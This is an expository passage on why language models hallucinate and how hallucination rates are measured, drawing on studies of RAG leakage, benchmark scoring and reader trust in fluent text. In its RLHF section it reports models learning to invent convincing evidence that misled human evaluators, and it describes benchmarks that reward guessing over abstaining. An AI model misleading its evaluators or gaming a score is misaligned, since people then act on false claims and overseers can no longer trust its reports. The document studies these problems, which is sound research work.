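Claim (d) in the contract example, that the fee is standard in the industry, can't have come from the contract. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls this parametric leakage, which occurs when an answer that should rest on retrieved documents comes from the model's training instead.

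To detect leakage, they used questions whose answers were missing from the documents. They had collected one web page for each of 1,000 factual questions, and 18 of those pages didn't contain the answer. A system that answers only from its documents should decline those 18 questions. They asked three commercial RAG systems each of the 18 questions three times, for 54 attempts per system.

| System | Answered, out of 54 | Correct among those answers |
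|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 |
| Google Gemini | 53 | 33 |

The Gemini system answered nearly every time, even though its instructions were to rely on the documents and included wording for declining. Overall, 45 of the 74 answers were correct, so the models must have learned many of these facts in training. When the facts are public, this leakage from training often does no visible harm. But the training data don't contain the right answer to a question about a private contract, so a model that answers from training will make one up.

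The experiment used only eighteen questions, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, one of the companies compared. The Gemini system used a small, fast model with minimal reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that leakage happens, but it doesn't reliably show which company's product is best.

Leakage can also override information in the prompt. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists and then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In their example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the important modern physicist who did not come up with special relativity. It may still pick Einstein, because special relativity and Einstein occur together so often in its training text. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent depending on the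 model and its settings. Many of these errors came from models that had the relevant knowledge, since they answered correctly when the researchers asked about the facts separately.

Another of their questions is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, the usual advice for short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, Gemini made 18 errors, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182. The researchers designed the questions to trick models, so these figures don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

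Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that the odds of the wrong answer grow with how much more often the misleading association occurs in training than the correct one. But the proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidate answers, which is a large part of what the theorem is meant to explain. The experiments are more convincing, and they suggest that unusual contract terms deserve extra care. If most contracts of some type have a notice period of 30 days and this one has 45, the model may answer 30.

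### Training on what people approve of

After pretraining, developers train their models further, partly on human judgements. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The scores can only reflect what the raters noticed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference.

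*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Its 7-billion-parameter models are long out of date, so its percentages are too, but the design is still relevant because the human judges were given the source.

The main task used passages of about 5,000 tokens, roughly a dozen pages. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. The researchers applied RLHF with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Then 35 paid evaluators judged answers to 250 questions, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each. In a parallel experiment, ten students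 had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

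Correctness barely changed, so the evaluators were approving more wrong answers. The last two columns include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

The model invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model's arguments also became more consistent, whereas before RLHF it had sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of approval, the model misled people far less often, so the problem seems to lie in what the reward measured rather than in reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators had only three minutes to read a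 dozen pages, and they might have done better with more time.

Later work supports part of this account. Naboulsi tested twelve publicly available models at different stages of training with 900 questions about court cases and about scientific and medical literature. The share of fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent before post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) to 56.7 percent after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect, so length alone can't be the reason. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the output of post-trained models higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

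But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be greatest on the questions where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, and it wasn't. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that post-trained models follow instructions and so supply citations when told to. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven".

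Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which human feedback also reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can recognise many of these, but they are much less likely to notice an invented fee in a contract they have three minutes to read.

### Why pretraining produces errors at all

Kalai and colleagues offer the best-known general explanation of hallucination. Most of them worked at OpenAI when they published it as a preprint in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, so their argument is primarily about factuality.

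Their starting point is that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we label a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

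err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it labels wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. The model can also reject valid texts because it gives each of them too little probability. If it is well calibrated, it still gives low-probability texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does, and if errors vastly outnumber valid texts, most of that total goes to errors.

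For example, a question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model mislabels 20 percent of the test items, it must generate errors at least 39 percent of the time.

The argument needs δ to be small, where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels "valid" and the total that the training distribution gives them. A model with a small δ is calibrated in the same way as a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because as long as it exists, scaling the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly and its δ would be large.

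So errors should be common where valid and invalid texts are hard to tell apart. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, and models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model either picked up the date in training or has nothing to go on. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific result:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, |E| is now the number of wrong answers per question, and sr is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get roughly 20 percent wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how much of a population remains unseen. The two middle terms subtract about one percentage point with a billion examples and about twelve with a million, so the result is only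 informative for very large training sets.

Some errors need a different explanation. Language models are notorious for inventing references, even though the titles of publications usually appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Recent evidence suggests that models may also make things up when they have stored the relevant fact but fail to recall it. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in a context resembling the original article. By that measure, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when asked directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures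 fell to 11 or 12 percent. For well-documented facts, then, failed recall seems to be a bigger problem than missing knowledge. The result may not extend to a date that appeared once in an obituary, because Wikipedia is probably among the most heavily used training texts.

### Why guessing pays

Pretraining can only be part of the explanation, because developers could train a model afterwards to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do so because the usual tests reward guessing.

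Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so any guess that might be correct has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

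On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent correctly, got 76.8 percent wrong and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly but got only 20.8 percent wrong. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question itself that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the people setting the test want it to have before it answers. The average score for answering is then

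p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only above that level of confidence.

| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at p = 0.6 | Average score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2; the *Nature* version gives 3.) A penalty of 1 is enough to reverse the ranking of the two OpenAI models. On a scale where 100 means every answer is correct, o4-mini would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

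In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this method made all four models look worse. GPT-5's accuracy, for instance, fell from 49 to 42 percent. Once the questions stated the penalty, the method improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

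The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how much hallucination this causes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers can penalise wrong answers in training whatever public leaderboards measure, and OpenAI's published rules for its models already treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. The incentive is real, but nobody has measured how strongly it affects the models people use.

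Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply with the counterexample of a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to answer what it can, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible because the program avoids false answers by leaving most questions unanswered.

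### From remembered facts to a given document

Most of this argument is about questions that a model answers from memory. A contract that a company signed last month isn't in the training data, so the number of facts that appear exactly once in that data is irrelevant to whether a model gets the contract's exit fee right.

The general inequality does carry over, because its full version allows any kind of prompt, including one that contains a contract. But it only implies errors if valid answers are hard to recognise. With the contract in the prompt, it's easy to tell that "24 months" is right and "36 months" is wrong, so the rate of wrong labels is close to zero and the inequality no longer implies any errors. It implies more errors if the valid answer is that a 300-page contract has no rule on early exit, because recognising this requires going through the whole contract.

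A model can answer incorrectly even when the prompt contains the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. The related model DeepSeek-R1 had no extra information, but it counted correctly by spelling out the word in its reasoning.

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, an idealisation that favours the models. For documents, this assumption fails if an error means an unsupported claim, because the training text must be full of such claims. People who write about a document routinely add what they know from elsewhere, as the BBC journalists did in their summaries. A model that imitated them perfectly would do the same, however much data it learned from. Plain imitation may therefore be a more important cause of unsupported claims than anything in the theorem.

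Kalai and colleagues point out that grading also rewards guessing in RAG systems, since a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing. The document test by Jacovi and colleagues, however, fails an answer if any claim lacks support, so developers seeking a high score have less to gain from guesses.

Confidence is also the wrong standard for this kind of work. The threshold t refers to the probability that an answer is true, but a model could be 99 percent sure that suppliers often charge for early exit even if nothing in the contract supports it. A test of document work therefore has to mark a true answer as wrong if the source doesn't contain it. Do Rosario and colleagues did this for the 18 questions that their documents didn't answer, deducting four points for any attempt. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, 33 of the Gemini system's 53 answers would have counted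 in its favour.

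## How often current models go beyond their source

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from about 3 percent to well over 50 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests rather than between the models. A low figure may be the rate for short summaries of articles, and a high one the rate for single claims about specialist papers that a model cites from memory. Most of the figures are for models released in 2025 and early 2026. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, may do better, although in some of these tests a new model did worse than the one it replaced.

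### How testers arrive at a rate

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and a hallucination detector, has published a ranking of models since 2023. It gives every model the same articles, one at a time, and tells it to summarise each using only that article. The instructions include "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The company's detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

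hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ summaries the model produced

Each part of this procedure affects the result. Long or technical articles produce higher hallucination rates than short, simple ones. If the instructions forbid inference, a sensible conclusion counts as an error. The denominator leaves out refusals, so refusing hard articles can lower a model's rate. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 articles and 100 of the summaries contain a hallucination, a rate of 10 percent. If it had refused the 200 hardest articles, which produced 60 of the bad summaries, its rate would be 40 out of 800, or 5 percent, though its other summaries would be no better. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

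The judge, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes too. If the true rate is r, and the judge flags a share s of the bad summaries and a share f of the good ones, then

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

If 2 percent of a model's summaries go beyond their source, a judge that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag 6.5 percent of all summaries. About three quarters of the flagged summaries will be fine. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the measured rate.

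### Summaries: the Vectara board and FaithJudge

Vectara's original test used 1,000 short articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). By August 2025, the lowest hallucination rates on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* were between 0.6 and about 1 percent, and the top models had become hard to tell apart.

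Later that year Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a page from a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Rates rose sharply because Vectara had changed the articles, adjusted the instruction and switched to the commercial version of its detector, not because the models had become worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent.

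Surprisingly, a small model beat much stronger ones. Models that reason at length may draw more connections between facts, which the instruction forbids. The detector may also be more likely to flag summaries that reword the article heavily. The rates alone aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, examined how reliable such detectors are. They used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, in which people had marked the hallucinations. The set is deliberately hard because its makers picked articles on which detectors disagreed. The best existing method reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8 percent. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed, so guessing scores 50 percent.

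Their own method, FaithJudge, gives a language model the article along with other summaries of it that people have already marked for hallucinations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose to 84.0 percent. It caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. At that false alarm rate, even a model that never hallucinated would get a hallucination rate of about 13 percent on these articles. FaithJudge also flagged 34 of the 84 summaries whose additions were true but absent from the article, so it doesn't consistently accept or reject such additions.

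The FaithJudge board also covers question answering and overviews written from structured data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates of 6.26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.94 percent for GPT-4.1 and 16.05 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lowest is under 13 percent, so false alarms must be rarer across the whole board than on the FaithBench articles. All three models are now old. The method also works only on documents for which people have already marked other models' answers, so it is suitable for ranking models but not for checking a new contract.

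### Long answers: FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, the document test by Jacovi and colleagues at Google, is closer to office work. Each of its 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024) pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens, from a field such as finance, medicine or law, with a request that needs a long answer. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues introduced version 2, which keeps the prompts but uses new judges.

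The new judges are Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. An answer still fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or evades the request. The score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the two judges.

| Model | Score at launch, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
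| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |

The margin of sampling error is about 2 points for most models and 3.3 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5, so a newer version isn't necessarily more faithful. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Nearly a quarter of its answers still failed, although some of those may have been evasive rather than unsupported.

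The margins don't include the judges' own mistakes, which are considerable. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published percentages imply that people found something unsupported in 68 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 and wrongly failed 42 of the other 252. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with the human ratings more often than either model did, but it would have caught none of the unsupported answers. On average the two judges failed 30 percent of the answers, while people failed 21 percent, so the scores probably make models look somewhat worse than human ratings would.

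Changing the judges can move a score more than changing the model. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which lists scores from the first version, gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.3 percent. On the same prompts with the new judges it has 69.9 percent. Here are the failure rates for two Gemini models on the different boards:

| Test | What counts as a failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
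| FaithJudge | An answer the judge finds unfaithful | 6.3% | – |
| Vectara, new articles | A summary scoring below 0.5 | – | 13.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, version 1 | An unsupported claim, or an evasive answer | 14.7% | – |
| FACTS Grounding, version 2 | The same, with new judges | 30.1% | 31.0% |

Someone choosing a model can compare scores within one version of one leaderboard, but comparing a score of 6 percent on one leaderboard with 30 percent on another is meaningless.

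### Real references, unsupported claims

An answer can cite a real document that doesn't contain the claim. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) counted this error separately from invented references. They wrote 950 questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim, except in the programming questions. They gave the models no document to work from, so the source is whatever the model cites.

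A judge program splits each answer into claims, looks up the cited work on the web and reads its text, including PDFs. It then checks whether the work exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails, and partial support counts as no support. In one example, a model cites the paper behind SimpleQA correctly but says the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time, but a reader who only looked up the title would miss the error.

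Across the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0 percent without web search and 30.2 percent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning went from 53.8 to 38.2 percent. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that from the total gives the claims whose reference was right but whose content lacked support:

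| Model | Reference wrong | Reference right, claim unsupported | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search removed most of the false references for both models, but it made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.2 misreported a real paper. With search, checking that each reference exists would expose only about one in eight of GPT-5.2's hallucinated claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because many papers are PDFs that the models could not open from the links they found. They also observe that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT did, which probably made Claude's claims easier to support.

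Search didn't help everywhere. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, from 33.5 to 35.6 percent, and for Claude in programming, from 25.7 to 29.0 percent.

Each conversation had three turns, and in law, research and medicine the rate rose with each turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that between 4 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later. The share was below 10 percent for five of the seven models, so repeated references can explain only part of the rise. In programming the rate fell, apparently because these conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function.

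These rates are at the high end because Fan and colleagues looked for specialist material that is rare in training data. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The study's judge agreed with two postgraduate students on 87.9 percent of decisions about content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. That comparison covers only about 120 claims from ten answers.

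### A reporter's 300 documents

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) tested language models on the kind of document research a journalist might do. The researchers collected 300 documents on the attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, about half of them news articles and most of the rest legal documents. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from uploaded documents and cites them. Each tool received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which could take no more than 100.

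Of the 40 answers, 12 (30 percent) contained at least one hallucination. The counts were 2 of 15 for NotebookLM, 6 of 15 for Gemini and 4 of 10 for ChatGPT. (The paper's results section swaps the Gemini and ChatGPT counts, but ChatGPT was the tool with only ten answers.) One author marked all the answers, and because there were so few, the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from roughly 18 to 45 percent.

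The models rarely invented names or numbers, although several answers contained made-up quotations. More often, they interpreted their sources too confidently. They described an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as meant for legal practitioners without evidence in the text. They also dropped attributions, so a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

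A lost attribution is easy to miss because every important word of the claim is in the source, and the answer omits only the "according to". In market analysis, the same error would present a supplier's forecast as a fact about the market.

### When the documents have no answer

All of these tests mostly ask for information that some document contains. The exception is the set of 18 unanswerable questions that Do Rosario and colleagues used to detect leakage from training. The researchers found these unplanned gaps when they checked the finished collection, and kept them. The Gemini system answered in 98.1 percent of attempts and CustomGPT.ai's in 16.7 percent. With only 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's and OpenAI's results are too close to rank, but the difference between them and Gemini's is far too large to be chance.

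When the documents did contain the answer, CustomGPT.ai's system was wrong about 2.2 percent of the time and Gemini's about 2.4 percent. A company's overall rate of wrong or unsupported answers would therefore depend heavily on the share of its questions that its files don't answer. If that share were one in ten, the Gemini system would give such an answer to about 12 percent of all questions (0.1 × 98.1 + 0.9 × 2.4), and CustomGPT.ai's to under 4 percent.

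The lower figure came with refusals of many answerable questions. CustomGPT.ai's system declined 11.1 percent of all questions, even though only 1.8 percent lacked an answer. Most of these refusals occurred when its search returned no citations. Gemini's search attached passages to nearly every request, and the model answered whether or not the passages contained the answer. Nearly all the wrong answers from both systems came with retrieved sources, so the presence of a source does not show that it supports the answer.

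Tests of memory such as Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience measure what a model can reliably state from its parameters. AA-Omniscience rewards correct answers, penalises hallucinations and does not penalise refusals. A good score on such a test doesn't show that the model will stick to what a contract says.

### From one claim to a whole document

A model that gets 99 claims in 100 right sounds dependable. But a report with 50 claims gives it 50 chances to go wrong. If each claim has a 1 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsupported claim is

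1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 percent. The same calculation for other rates and lengths gives:

| Unsupported claims | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

For a long document, even one unsupported claim in a thousand leaves a sizeable risk.

Real errors are not independent and tend to cluster in the same answers. Clustering doesn't change the average number of unsupported claims, which stays at 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 per report, but it changes how many reports contain them. Suppose that nine reports in ten contain no unsupported claims, and that in the tenth each claim has a 10 percent chance of being unsupported. The average is still 1 percent per claim, but only about 10 percent of reports contain an error, and those contain about five each. In the most extreme case, all 50 claims are unsupported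 in 1 percent of reports and the other 99 percent have no errors. The share of reports with an error could also rise above 39 percent, to a maximum of 50, if errors were spread more evenly than chance would produce, but there is no obvious reason why they would be.

Hallucinations were strongly clustered in the newsroom study. The averages that Hagar and colleagues give for each tool imply that the 12 affected answers contained about 36 hallucinations. If those had been spread at random across all 40 answers, about 24 answers would have had at least one. Some of the difference comes from the tools, since Gemini averaged four hallucinations per affected answer and ChatGPT averaged 1.5. Clustering makes a manager's 50-claim report more likely to have no errors than the 39 percent figure suggests. It also means that one invented fee is a good reason to check every other claim in the report.

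## Why readers mistake fluent answers for supported ones

An invented fee in a report does no damage if the manager notices it before relying on it. A common explanation of why readers miss such claims can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. Readers who cannot judge the content of an answer judge it by cues, such as how easily it reads, how long and detailed it is, and how confident it sounds.
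2. In human writing, these cues go together with competence to some degree.
3. In a language model's output, the cues differ little between supported and unsupported claims.
4. Readers who go by the cues therefore accept unsupported claims almost as readily as supported ones, and they don't notice that their judgement has failed.

Readers will mistake fluent answers for supported ones if they rely on these cues and the cues are nearly useless in model output. This conclusion doesn't depend on the claim about human writing, but that claim explains why sensible people rely on the cues. Whether readers notice the mistake is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

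### Judging an answer by how it reads

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in a statement. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easily read statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether they were true. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Hearing or reading a statement more than once has a larger effect, about half a standard deviation.

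*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, a review by Reber and Unkelbach (2010), reports that other sources of ease work in much the same way. People found "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than the non-rhyming "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". They seem unable to tell whether a feeling of ease comes from clear print, a rhyme or an idea they have met before. Enjoying careful thinking doesn't obviously help. The five experiments in *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* gave some evidence that, without a warning, people who enjoy thinking hard are more prone to believe repeated statements.

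In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length and wording of language models' answers affect people's confidence in them. The 301 participants, all in the United States, read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. These models are now old, and the participants had no document to check the answers against.

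For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. With GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest version, typically nine words, had no explanation, only the answer and the model's stated confidence. People trusted answers with longer explanations more, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

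Wording also strongly affected people's ratings, which were highest for answers that began "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues (2024) had also studied how people respond to such phrases, but in a simulated trivia task without real model output.

In a smaller study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged longer answers to open questions, again without a given source. The answers came from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat, and the evaluators didn't know which chatbot had produced which answer. The study had three rounds, with ten questions about public events, seven about everyday problems and six designed to mislead, some of them about things that don't exist. The evaluators tended to take length and the number of references as signs of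 quality, whether or not the references were relevant. They scored qualities such as correctness, depth and consistency on separate scales, but often confused them and seemed to score their overall impression. The evaluators were members of the research team, and two colleagues interpreted their comments, so the study describes how the mistake happens better than it shows how common it is.

These participants had little to go on besides length and wording, so it is hardly surprising that they used them. Steyvers and colleagues told people in the trivia experiment not to look anything up, and most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions themselves. Relying on "I am not sure" is even sensible if a model uses the phrase when it is likely to be wrong. Training can also reverse the habit of trusting what is easy to read. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which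 every easily readable statement in a training phase was false, and participants were afterwards more inclined to believe the statements that were hard to read. The evidence therefore supports the argument as stated, that readers rely on these cues when they have nothing better to use. It is weak evidence about readers who know the subject or can consult the document.

### Why the habit works with human writers

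Before language models, writing a good text usually took effort and some knowledge of the subject. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how informative this effort was on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short programming jobs. They scored how closely each written application fitted the job advertisement. Before language models came into wide use, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in this score as much as a 26-dollar reduction in the bid, in a market where bids ranged from 30 to 250 dollars. They had good reason to, because the estimated correlation between tailoring and ability was 0.55, while a worker's visible record on the site, including reputation, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

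This evidence concerns tailoring rather than smooth prose, and the figure of 0.55 comes from an economic model because ability can't be observed directly. Confident, articulate people can also be wrong, but the argument holds if the cues are even somewhat informative, as they clearly were in this market.

Readers also start out inclined to believe. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, argues that people trust what others tell them by default and don't consider that it might be a lie until something makes them suspicious. Levine considers this default useful because communication would be nearly impossible without it. Levine's web page, also titled *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, describes an early experiment in which participants leaned towards belief even after the researchers had made them highly suspicious. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare this theory with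 a rival in which people reason from whatever information is available. The two theories describe different mental processes but predict much of the same behaviour. Both are about people who may be lying, so applying them to software is a guess, but a reasonable one as long as readers treat a chatbot's answer like a statement from a colleague.

Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to ask when it is reasonable to believe a statement because it is easy to process:

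p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) ÷ [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)]

One argument for trusting fluency starts from the cautious assumption that false statements are as likely to be fluent as true ones. Then p(fluent | true) and p(fluent | false) cancel out, and p(true | fluent) equals p(true). On this argument, fluency is a reliable cue as long as most of the statements a person meets are true.

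Even if most statements are true, fluency helps a reader tell true from false only if true statements tend to be more fluent. If fluency is unrelated to truth and 90 percent of all statements are true, then 90 percent of the fluent ones are true as well, and someone who believed everything would do just as well as someone who paid attention to fluency. Reber and Unkelbach suggest two reasons why true statements might be more fluent. The pyramid of Cheops has one correct height and any number of wrong ones, so people should meet the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. True statements also have to be consistent with each other, and coherent text is easier to process.

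### What changes with a language model

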